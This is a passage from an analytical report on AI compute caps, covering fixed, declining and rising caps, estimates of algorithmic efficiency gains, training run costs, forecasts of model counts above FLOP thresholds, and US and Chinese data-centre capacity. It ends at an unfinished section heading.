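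Countries would first have to divide the permits among themselves. According to the same review, this would probably be the hardest part of the agreement to negotiate, and there is no obvious compromise. The review discusses robots, and China has more of them than the United States. Dividing permits by population would reduce China's lead, but the United States would object to dividing them by what each country already had.

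On compute, the two countries would probably switch positions, because the United States has far more of it. The table compares the division before Plan A's agreement with the one the plan reaches in 2040, both as Davidson reports them, alongside approximate shares of today's world population.

| Basis | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute before the agreement | 80 per cent | 8 per cent | 12 per cent |
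| Compute in 2040 under Plan A | 35 per cent | 20 per cent | 45 per cent |
| Population | 4 per cent | 17 per cent | 79 per cent |

Allocating compute by population would cut the American share to a twentieth of its starting level, which no American government is likely to accept. Allocating it by existing holdings would leave only 12 per cent for all countries other than the United States and China. The plan gives the United States and the rest of the world shares between those two results, but it gives China more than either rule would. Davidson considers this a serious risk. If the agreement collapsed, China would be much closer to the United States in compute than it is today and would also have all the published algorithms.

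A larger national share doesn't guarantee more developers, because a government could give all its permits to one favoured company. Permits also don't settle what people may do with the chips. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), another critique on LessWrong, objects that Plan A has no procedure for deciding this. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that learns on the job, and the American president and Xi Jinping argue by phone until they agree to ban it. One of Plan A's authors replied that the plan would still be better than the present situation, partly because more companies in more countries would have frontier AI. If the treaty included a schedule, the two leaders would at least not have to argue about the pace of increases.

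### Limiting the share of compute spent on research

AI Futures has recently put more effort into a simpler measure that a single government, or the companies themselves, could adopt sooner. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that AI companies might have to spend at least 70 per cent of their compute on serving customers and 25 per cent on safety work that they publish, leaving 5 per cent for everything else. The government would measure the capability of new models and adjust the percentages.

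They also suggest an alternative that works like a rising cap. Companies could use a model to automate AI research only if it had finished training at least, say, nine months earlier. The permitted level would rise as newer models passed that age, without officials having to set it.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, November 2026) proposes a direct limit on the share of compute that goes to making models more capable, including experiments, data generation and training. Auditors would check each company's records of how it used its chips. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a limit of 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent disaster, and would use it to negotiate Plan A or a nearly complete halt like MIRI's.

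In their example, a company spends 64 per cent of its compute on capability research, so the 15 per cent limit would cut this by about three-quarters. But the amount allowed grows with the company's total compute. A company that doubled its compute every year would return to its original level of research in a little over two years. The limit therefore works like a cap that rises as each company buys chips, and it favours the companies that can buy them fastest.

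Limiting capability research to 15% of each company's chips would also preserve the ratio between large and small companies. A company with a million chips could use 150,000 for capability research, and a rival with 100,000 could use 15,000. If the limit applied only to companies at the frontier, the rival could use all 100,000 and would have two-thirds as many research chips as the leader. That would help entrants more than any of the schedules for a FLOP cap, but every company that caught up would have to come under the limit too, or the delay would end.

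## How fast training efficiency improves and which developers gain

Supporters of fixed, declining and rising caps disagree partly about how fast training efficiency will improve. If it improves slowly, a fixed cap stays effective for longer and a declining cap needs smaller cuts. Estimates of the improvement range from less than twofold to 60-fold a year, but they measure different things.

### Estimates of the yearly gain

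The familiar estimate that training efficiency improves threefold a year comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), in which Anson Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the pre-training compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites this alongside similar results, including a finding that the compute needed for a given accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also finds an improvement of about threefold a year, but in the cost of running models, which a training cap doesn't restrict. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold for efficiency gains, citing a 2024 study.

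*Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* (Scher, 2025) found much faster gains among models released between 2023 and 2025. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, Scher measured how quickly the smallest training run that reached that score shrank. The median reduction was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted toward the scores Scher trusted most was about 60-fold.

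The 60-fold figure is the higher of two summaries of the same data. It also exceeds Scher's own best guess, which is 20-fold with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to 200-fold. The results for individual scores ran from about twofold to 30,000-fold, which suggests that the method is very noisy. A commenter objected to the method because of this noise and because developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks. But the commenter's own forecast implied that the compute needed to reach one particular score would fall about 13-fold in a year, not far from Scher's 20-fold.

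Scher's figures are higher partly because they include post-training and distillation, whereas the 2024 paper covered only pre-training. Scher also measured catch-up, meaning how little compute later developers need to match a capability that already exists. Later developers know that the result is possible, may learn the leader's methods and can train on the leader's outputs. None of this helps a developer trying to build something better than any existing model.

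In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho reviews the published estimates and concludes that training efficiency improves about tenfold a year, including gains from post-training, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to 50-fold. The review covers a 2025 study by Ho and colleagues, which found a sixfold annual improvement, and one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, which found threefold. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". One of Ho's papers assumed that every company had equally good methods at any given date, and Whitfill argued that, because of this assumption, the true rate might be as much as nine times slower.

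Researchers get lower figures when they run controlled experiments instead of comparing published models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with public methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Newer methods and data together cut the compute required for a given benchmark score by about 1.6-fold a year. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a set loss as fast as possible. Efficiency rose about 1.6-fold a year with the data held constant, and perhaps 2.2-fold once Gundlach allowed for better data.

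| Source | What it measured | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small experiments, public methods and data | 1.6-fold |
| Gundlach | Speedrun contest, same data throughout | 1.6-fold |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 3-fold |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Mostly pre-training | 3-fold |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Mostly pre-training | 6-fold |
| Ho (2026) | Best guess, including post-training | 10-fold |
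| Scher, median | Catch-up, 2023 to 2025 | 16-fold |
| Scher, weighted average | Catch-up, 2023 to 2025 | 60-fold |

The low figures probably understate progress at the frontier. Patel and Han used at most 10^19 FLOP per run, a ten-millionth of a 10^26 FLOP run, and tested neither synthetic data nor post-training. They also chose one method and one dataset to represent each year, which may not have been the best available.

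### What the range means for a declining cap

Suppose a declining cap starts at 10^26 FLOP and the government wants to keep permitted models equally capable. If efficiency triples every year, the cap must fall to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP after three years, slightly less than MIRI's estimate for DeepSeek-R1. If efficiency grows 60-fold a year, the cap must fall to 4.6 × 10^20 FLOP over the same period. At the chip speed that MIRI assumes, a single H100 could complete a training run of that size in less than six days.

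The government must choose the size of the cuts without knowing how fast training efficiency will improve. The table shows how the effective compute of the largest permitted run would change over three years if the government guessed that rate correctly or incorrectly.

| Yearly cut in the cap | Cap after three years (FLOP) | Efficiency grows 3-fold a year | 10-fold a year | 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
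| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^24 | No change | 37 times larger | 8,000 times larger |
| 10-fold | 10^23 | 37 times smaller | No change | 216 times larger |
| 60-fold | 4.6 × 10^20 | 8,000 times smaller | 216 times smaller | No change |

If the cap falls more slowly than training efficiency improves, newcomers can overtake the models trained before the cap. If it falls faster, the older models' lead grows each year, even if old and new models were level when the law took effect.

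The right estimate depends on what the government wants to prevent. If it wants to stop more developers from matching the pre-cap models, it needs a catch-up rate like Scher's, because those developers can distil the old models. If it only wants to stop anyone from surpassing those models, it needs a rate that leaves out distillation. Ho notes that copying a model trained with 10^25 FLOP lets someone match it with less compute, but doesn't show anyone how to train a better model with 10^25 FLOP. If a government with the second aim cut the cap 60-fold a year, it would probably be cutting far more than it needed to.

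### Whether researchers can still find better methods

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett examined whether a compute cap would slow the efficiency gains themselves. Barnett listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 models or in DeepSeek-V3, choosing those models because Meta and DeepSeek had described their training in detail. For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute used in all the original paper's experiments and recorded the speed of the hardware.

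Many of the innovations took little compute to develop. The experiments that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP and ran on a machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no FLOP because they were faster ways to do the same calculation, so researchers could check them without training whole models. Some of these nine still needed a lot of hardware. Developing one technique for large-scale training took the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

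Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have produced under a limit. The study's limits are much tighter than a training-compute cap because they restrict all of a researcher's experiments together, or the hardware a researcher may own. A limit equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half the innovations, as would a limit of eight H100s. GPT-2 took roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimation method, about 500 times less than MIRI's proposed cap for a single run. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

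That conclusion may weaken with time. The compute used to develop an innovation has grown about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that took almost no FLOP. At that pace, Barnett's projected median of 10^24 FLOP in 2028 would reach 10^26 FLOP around 2033, so a fixed cap of 10^26 FLOP would interfere little with research before then. A cap that started at 10^26 FLOP now and fell threefold a year would meet the rising median around 2030, though researchers could still divide the work among smaller runs.

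The study also undercounts the compute that research requires. It counts only the experiments in the paper that introduced each innovation, so it misses failed attempts and much of the later work to check that the method still helped in larger models. It excludes post-training and the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. However, researchers had little reason to economise when compute was plentiful, and under a cap they would probably run smaller experiments and abandon unpromising ones sooner.

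### Gains that need large training runs

Even if researchers can discover a method with little compute, developers may need a large training run to benefit from it. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, call such methods compute-dependent. To test the idea, they trained small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, adding one method at a time, and compared how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. In the next table, a gain of 2 means the method halved the compute required, and a gain below 1 means the method increased it.

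| Method | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Layer normalisation keeps the numbers inside a model within a stable range, and rotary position embeddings encode the order of the words. Both helped the smaller and the larger model. The other methods change attention, the step in which a transformer relates each word to the others. FlashAttention saved time but hardly any FLOP. Multi-query attention, which saves memory, and sparse attention, which skips some comparisons between words, both made the smaller model less efficient but did little harm to the larger one.

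These results fit the theory but don't prove it. The larger model had only about twice as many parameters as the smaller one, and neither compute-dependent method showed a gain in efficiency. The paper reports gains of 0.93 and 0.96 for these methods in the larger model, but it also reports that both reached a lower minimum loss than the unmodified model, which by its own definition should have given a gain of at least 1. The two figures are best read as roughly equal to the unmodified model's efficiency. The combined gain from the three methods that supposedly work at any size fell by almost half in the larger model.

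Sanderson and colleagues rely on earlier publications for their estimates of big gains at large scale. They estimate that the transformer reduced the compute required 20- to 50-fold. They put the gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, at 7- to 11-fold. The upper figure comes from comparing DeepSeek-V3 with Llama 3.1-405B, two models that also differed in other ways.

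Gundlach and colleagues tested the same idea more directly in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of language model, across a range of sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss, which took larger runs. Most of the smaller innovations they tested gave about the same benefit at every size, and together these cut the compute needed by a factor of less than 10.

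They then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023. With that much compute, training methods had become about 3,360 times as efficient since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of the gain came from two changes, the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold, or 1.3-fold a year.

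Ho finds this plausible but notes that it requires a long extrapolation, since the LSTM runs stopped below 10^17 FLOP, at least five orders of magnitude short of the sizes that matter. Gundlach's later study also found no strong dependence on scale among the speedrun's innovations, though these were much smaller improvements than the transformer.

### What a cap would do to the gains

Gundlach and colleagues warn that limits on compute, including legal ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress. The apparent contradiction with Barnett arises because Barnett estimates the compute needed to find a method, while Gundlach and colleagues estimate the compute needed to benefit from one. Developing the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, but its advantage was much greater in runs hundreds of times that size.

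*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version of the second effect. Capability is usually modeled as the product of algorithmic quality A and training compute T, so better algorithms always help. In the extreme version, they help only while A is less than T. Once A reaches T, better algorithms don't raise capability until developers can train with more compute. Under a fixed cap, progress would then stop, however many new methods human or AI researchers discovered.

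Recent models suggest that any such ceiling is still distant. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Ho calculates that this implies a gain of two- to fivefold a year with compute held constant, as it would be under a fixed cap. Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models used no more than 10^26 FLOP, which also shows that a company can keep improving its models without exceeding a fixed amount of compute.

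Better data may explain much of this. In Patel and Han's experiment, better data accounted for a 12-fold gain over six years and better models for a 3.7-fold gain. Developers can use better data without a bigger training run. Patel and Han also relay researcher Ryan Greenblatt's remark that automated researchers could test many of these data improvements by training models on different datasets. If so, AI systems could speed up progress under a cap. But most of the datasets in the experiment were different selections from the same collection of web pages, and there is a limit to how much developers can gain by filtering a fixed collection.

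Tom Davidson, who criticised Plan A, doubts that progress depends on very large runs. He argues that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though few organisations can afford frontier runs (reported in Josephson, 2025, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*). Josephson, who worked on the study with Sanderson, replies that leading companies' "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more than independent researchers have. If Josephson is right, even a low cap on individual runs would still allow experiments of that size, leaving those companies well equipped to find new methods.

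### Which developers receive the gains

Mertens and colleagues divided the progress of 809 language models into gains that all developers shared and gains specific to individual companies. Between early 2023 and late 2024, shared progress cut the compute required for a given benchmark score 7.5-fold, or roughly 3.5-fold a year. All ten major developers they examined also used compute more efficiently than small developers did. DeepSeek's advantage was 2.3-fold and Microsoft's about 60-fold.

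A large advantage of this kind can come without a secret algorithm, since Mertens and colleagues also count good datasets and the use of stronger models as teachers. Ho cites Microsoft's Phi models as an example of what synthetic data can do. A newcomer could copy that approach if it had access to a strong enough teacher. Companies also don't repeat their best results every time. Among models from the same developer, the most efficient tenth used compute at least 41 times as efficiently as the least efficient tenth.

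Differences in method were much smaller at the frontier. The best model early in the data was Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best later on was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The study's estimates imply that OpenAI's better methods were worth slightly more than a doubling of compute, with a wide margin of error. A cap that gave two large companies equal compute might therefore leave them fairly close in capability, but a small company without comparable data or teacher models would probably remain much further behind.

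Public methods alone may not let entrants keep pace with leaders. Both estimates of 1.6-fold a year describe gains that anyone can use, since Patel and Han relied on published work and the speedrun documents every record. If leaders gained threefold a year and an entrant gained 1.6-fold, the entrant's efficiency would fall behind by a factor of 6.6 in three years. This probably overstates the gap, because both estimates come from small models, and an entrant training near the cap could use public methods that work better in large runs.

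Methods that need scale hurt very small developers the most. Estimates by Gundlach and colleagues imply that, between 10^16 and 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a training run with a tenth of the compute had an efficiency gain about 2.3 times smaller over eleven years. A company with a tenth of the leader's compute therefore lost only a little each year, but a university with a millionth of it missed nearly all the benefit of the largest advances. Gundlach and colleagues compare progress at the university's scale to ordinary hardware improvement.

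Patel and Han suggest that careful data filtering matters most for small models, which have little capacity to waste, while large models can tolerate poorer data. They also argue that many model improvements were valuable mainly because they made very large runs possible, by preventing training from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Companies with smaller runs had little use for these improvements.

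Large companies also find it easier to recognise a valuable method. Some methods look useless in small experiments but prove valuable in large ones, while others look promising and then fail at larger scale. A company that can afford many runs near the cap can test both kinds, but an entrant that can afford only one has to guess or wait for someone else to publish.

### How close cheap models can get

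*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, with its argument that diminishing returns will eventually shrink the leaders' advantage, offers newcomers a more hopeful forecast. For a follower whose spending never grows, Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the difference in loss peaks and begins to shrink

ln[ln(g_h × g_a × g_i) ÷ ln(g_h × g_a)] ÷ (α × ln g_i)

years after the follower's budget was enough for the best model in the world. Here g_h, g_a and g_i are the yearly growth factors of hardware, algorithmic efficiency and the leader's spending, and α is 0.155, the rate at which loss falls with compute. With their figures of 1.4, 2.8 and 3.57, the difference peaks after about 3.3 years. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, it would peak after 2.0 years, and if it grew 1.6-fold, after 4.8.

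The forecast assumes that everyone trains on the same kind of data with equally good algorithms, which the same lead author's work on scale-dependent gains calls into question. It also assumes that models learn only to predict text, so they all approach the same limit, and that a smaller difference in loss means a smaller difference in usefulness. The paper behind the forecast shows that the difference in usefulness takes longer to shrink for tasks with several steps, because a model has to get every step right.

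They are unsure whether the forecast applies to reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which can teach a model things that human text doesn't contain. The forecast may also fail in competitive settings, where a slight advantage can decide who wins. These exceptions matter more now that developers put so much effort into post-training.

The evidence for convergence is mixed. Among models that cost about the same to use, the best has come much closer to the best model at any price. This mainly helps customers, who can run a good model without having trained it. For training, the underlying paper had to use the number of parameters as a rough substitute for compute. The gap between small and large models appeared constant or growing, but the paper calls those data inconclusive.

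The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), a research brief about the paper, concludes that rules for the largest companies can work while those companies are clearly ahead, and that the companies can use that time to develop safety procedures before powerful models become common. It also concludes that restricting compute may not be enough after that, and that governments may also need to regulate data and algorithms.

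### Consequences for each schedule

Training efficiency would probably keep improving under a fixed cap, though perhaps more slowly than the highest estimates suggest. If efficiency at constant compute grows two- to fivefold a year, as the comparison with GPT-3 implies, developers at the cap would need 1.4 to 3.3 years to match a pre-cap model trained with ten times as much compute. A newcomer that reached the cap could use methods that need large runs, as the leaders do. The leaders' advantage in loss would also start shrinking once they reached the cap, because they could no longer offset diminishing returns by using more compute.

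Given Barnett's results, anyone relying on a fixed cap for safety can't expect it to slow research much. A very low cap might reduce how much developers gain from new methods, but Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation is too uncertain for a government to depend on this effect.

A declining cap is hardest on developers that rely on public methods. If the cap falls threefold a year to match the leaders' efficiency gains, the effective compute of the leaders' best permitted run would stay the same. A newcomer that trains at the cap but improves its efficiency only 1.6-fold a year would have 15 per cent of its starting effective compute after three years. Distillation from older models could make up some of the loss if the models' owners allowed it.

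The government would also have to measure how fast efficiency improves at the size of run it planned to permit. Cutting the cap 60-fold a year would shrink the largest legal run more than 200,000-fold in three years, and a rate measured on today's large runs might be far too high for such small ones.

A rising cap lets developers use methods that work only at larger scale, but at first only some can afford the larger runs. Each increase could therefore help the leading developers by more than the extra FLOP alone would. If efficiency grows tenfold a year and the cap fourfold, the effective compute of the largest permitted run grows 40-fold a year. A government that wanted effective compute to grow only fourfold a year would have to cut the cap by 60 per cent annually.

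## How many developers can afford a run at the cap

How many developers can afford a run at the cap depends first on where the government sets it, and then on how quickly budgets grow and computing gets cheaper. Many start-ups can afford a run of 10^24 FLOP, but one of 10^27 FLOP costs billions of dollars at rental prices.

### The price of a run

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, calculate the cost of a run as

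cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

where utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves. They assume Nvidia's H800 chip, with a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s, a utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent in pre-training and a rent of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. The table applies those assumptions to four sizes of run. The middle estimate uses 25 per cent utilisation and $2.25 an hour.

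| Run (FLOP) | Range of cost | Middle estimate | Chips needed to finish in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | $1.2 million to $5.6 million | $2.5 million | 470 |
| 10^25 | $12 million to $56 million | $25 million | 4,700 |
| 10^26 | $120 million to $560 million | $250 million | 47,000 |
| 10^27 | $1.2 billion to $5.6 billion | $2.5 billion | 470,000 |

These are prices for renting an older chip, and the leaders probably pay less. For a run the size of Grok 4, the formula gives $600 million to $2.8 billion, but Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI data that put the most expensive run so far in the hundreds of millions. The chip counts may also be high. MIRI's figures imply about a quarter as many, because MIRI assumes each chip works much closer to its peak speed. But reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pre-training, so a run that includes a lot of it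 costs more per FLOP.

Besides final training runs, developers pay for experiments, synthetic data and models they never release. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. The share was 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax, two Chinese companies that disclosed their research spending when they went public. At those ratios, a company that spends $250 million on final runs spends another $0.9 billion to $2.4 billion on other research compute. Z.ai and MiniMax each spent roughly $30 million on final runs over a year, about the price of one run at 10^25 FLOP.

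A follower might need fewer experiments because it can learn from the leaders what works. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea, and Anthropic has reported that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

### Cheaper chips and bigger budgets

Epoch AI projects that leading chips will get about 1.4 times as fast each year while their price rises by up to 20%, so a dollar will buy about 1.3 times as many operations each year. At that rate, a $250 million run would cost $67 million in five years. The earlier example of five developers used a rate of 1.4. At 1.3, a developer that starts at a tenth of a fixed cap and keeps its spending flat needs 8.8 years to reach the cap instead of 6.8.

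The leaders have raised their spending much faster than prices have fallen. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that the cost of the largest runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (95 per cent interval 2.0 to 3.1). Poleg's chart shows a roughly tenfold rise between GPT-4 and July 2026, which is closer to a doubling each year.

Total compute budgets, which also cover experiments and running models for customers, have grown faster than that. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Its spending has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold.

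To keep up with a cap that rises fourfold a year, a developer would have to raise its training budget about 3.1-fold a year, with cheaper chips supplying the rest of the increase. OpenAI's total compute spending grows at roughly that pace, and few other organisations could sustain it. If the cap rose 1.4-fold a year, the budget would have to grow by 8 per cent a year, which many mid-sized companies could manage once they had paid for the first run.

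Epoch AI has argued that better algorithms encourage leading AI companies to spend more, because they make a large training run more rewarding. They also make AI cheaper relative to human labour, so businesses buy more of it. Some commentators predicted instead that AI companies would buy fewer chips after DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about a tenth of the compute of comparable models. Whether total spending rises depends on how readily AI can replace other goods and services. If the elasticity of substitution, which measures this, is greater than one, cheaper AI takes a larger share of the economy's spending.

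Spending on AI compute has risen more than a thousandfold while algorithms improved. So better efficiency doesn't always reduce spending, though this doesn't show that it caused the rise. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which compute costs fall but use grows even faster. The Epoch AI essay includes a counterexample to its own thesis. Spending on computing infrastructure grew to about 1 per cent of GDP by 2000, and then that share shrank, perhaps because most buyers already had the devices they wanted. AI spending would follow the same path if people stopped finding new uses for AI.

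Under a cap, the leaders would still buy chips to serve their customers, and this demand could keep chips expensive for entrants. Axios reports that even record investment was not enough to meet demand for compute. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest cloud companies will invest $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027.

### Models above a fixed line

Other developers have quickly reached levels of compute that only a few could once afford. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) lists 2 models above 10^23 FLOP in 2017, 5 by 2020, 32 by 2022 and 127 by 2024, plus 94 more that had probably exceeded that threshold. Bernardi and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3.

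Far fewer developers have passed the higher thresholds. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP. They came from 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the models. The other nine developers included the French start-up Mistral and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 had estimates above 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI calls the estimate for Claude speculative.

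Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast these numbers to 2028. They first project the total compute the world will use for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. This rate is an average of a detailed forecast of 3.4-fold, weighted three-quarters, and a historical trend of 6.3-fold, weighted one-quarter. They assign 40 per cent of each year's total to training released models for 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent for later years. They assume that the largest run each year takes between 5 and 50 per cent of this training compute. They divide the training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions they found in Epoch AI's data for 2017 to 2023.

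They ran the model 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs. The table gives median forecasts, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets. The first three rows are running totals, and the last counts only models released in that year.

| Models | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, total | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, total | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
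| Above 10^27 FLOP, total | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
| Within tenfold of the largest run, new that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

Kumar and Manning tested the method on 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within its 90 per cent range. This is a fairly weak test, because they used data from the same years to build the model. The data also omit many smaller models. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that probably exceeded 10^23 FLOP, but classed only 156 of them as notable enough for the dataset behind both forecasts. Counts for a compute threshold far below the frontier are therefore probably too low.

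So far the forecast for 10^25 FLOP looks reasonable. Epoch AI counted 33 models by mid-2025, which was within the forecast range for the end of that year. Adding the 22 models it could not rule out gives 55, which was also within the range. A less reliable source, the summary site Tech Jack Solutions, reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI found the number of models above the EU's threshold had more than doubled. If the starting point was 33, the total had passed 66 and was approaching the 2026 median of 77 or more.

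The forecasts for 10^26 FLOP are harder to check. Epoch AI's median is about 80 models by the start of 2028, compared with Kumar and Manning's 47. Both may be too high if developers have turned away from larger training runs. Transformer reported that companies no longer saw enough benefit from ever-larger pre-training runs, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models were trained with no more than 10^26 FLOP.

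### Why one number grows and the other stays flat

In the historical data, the models in each tenfold band of size together used roughly ten times as much compute as those in the band below, so each band had about the same number of models. In Kumar and Manning's forecast, the band just below the largest run gains about 15 models a year, however large that run is.

As the largest run grows, more of these bands lie above a fixed line each year. If the largest run grows about fourfold a year, roughly six-tenths of a band moves above the line annually, which adds about nine models to the number released above it each year. The medians follow this pattern closely, with 22 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2025, 32 in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028.

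Neither forecast includes a cap, but the developers that would pass a given compute threshold without one are roughly the same developers that could train at that threshold if it became the cap. The forecasts therefore support the claim that more developers can reach a fixed cap over time. If the average number of models per developer stayed the same as in Epoch AI's 2025 list, the 81 models forecast to exceed 10^26 FLOP in 2028 would come from about 30 developers. The true number would probably be lower, since the leading developers keep adding models to the total.

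If a cap rose as fast as the largest training run would have grown without a law, roughly the same number of models would be near the limit each year. In the median forecast, only six to eight models a year use at least about a third as much compute as the largest run. Those models could come from a few developers or from many. Kumar and Manning note that if the largest run takes half of all training compute, at most two developers can train at that scale, but if it takes 5 per cent, twenty can.

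A cap that rose more slowly would still fall further behind the largest uncapped run each year. If that run grew 4.1-fold a year and the cap 1.4-fold, the gap between them on a logarithmic scale would grow about three-quarters as fast as under a fixed cap.

These conclusions depend on developers continuing to increase their spending. On a fixed budget, a developer would need almost nine years of falling chip prices to go from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, so most of the forecast growth must come from larger budgets. If a cap made investors less willing to pay for training, fewer developers would reach the cap. The number of developers near the frontier is also very uncertain. Epoch AI extrapolates a weak historical trend to 11 models within a factor of ten of the largest run in 2030, but its alternative scenarios give 3 and 56.

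### Who has the chips to follow a rising cap

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Their share of ownership overstates their control of training, because the cloud companies among them rent chips to others, and Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI. An entrant can therefore lease a cluster instead of spending the $38 billion it takes to build a typical one-gigawatt data centre, but it may have to lease from a company that sells competing models.

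The difference between countries is larger still. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated that the Inner Mongolian site had the computing capacity of about 81,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. They used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate how much power the site could supply to its chips, and combined this with data on Huawei's chip sales. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times Horinger's capacity. Only two of the other Chinese sites they examined were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

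At 25 per cent utilisation, Horinger could complete a run of about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, and Colossus 2 could complete about 2.4 × 10^27. Both could train at a fixed cap of 10^26 FLOP. If that cap started now and rose fourfold a year, the largest permitted run would take Horinger more than 100 days after about seven months, even with the building Epoch AI expects to open there this month. Colossus 2 could keep up for more than two years without adding chips.

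Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028, at a total cost of $13.3 billion. Its capacity would grow about 1.45-fold a year from August 2026, enough to keep pace with a cap that rose 1.4-fold a year. The largest American sites are growing faster. Lee expects Microsoft's Wisconsin data centre to be capable of more than 225 GPT-4-sized training runs a month by the end of 2027, about ten times as many as the company's Atlanta site could do two years earlier.

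Huawei could link several sites, but it also has far fewer chips to put in them. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing capacity as Nvidia. Memory is one of the main constraints. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in usable high-bandwidth memory, which advanced AI chips need, to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But it expects Nvidia's lead in computing per gigabyte of that memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold over the same period. A cap that rose quickly would therefore favour developers with access to Nvidia's chips, which would depend partly on export controls.

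### The dispute over a 10^25 FLOP threshold

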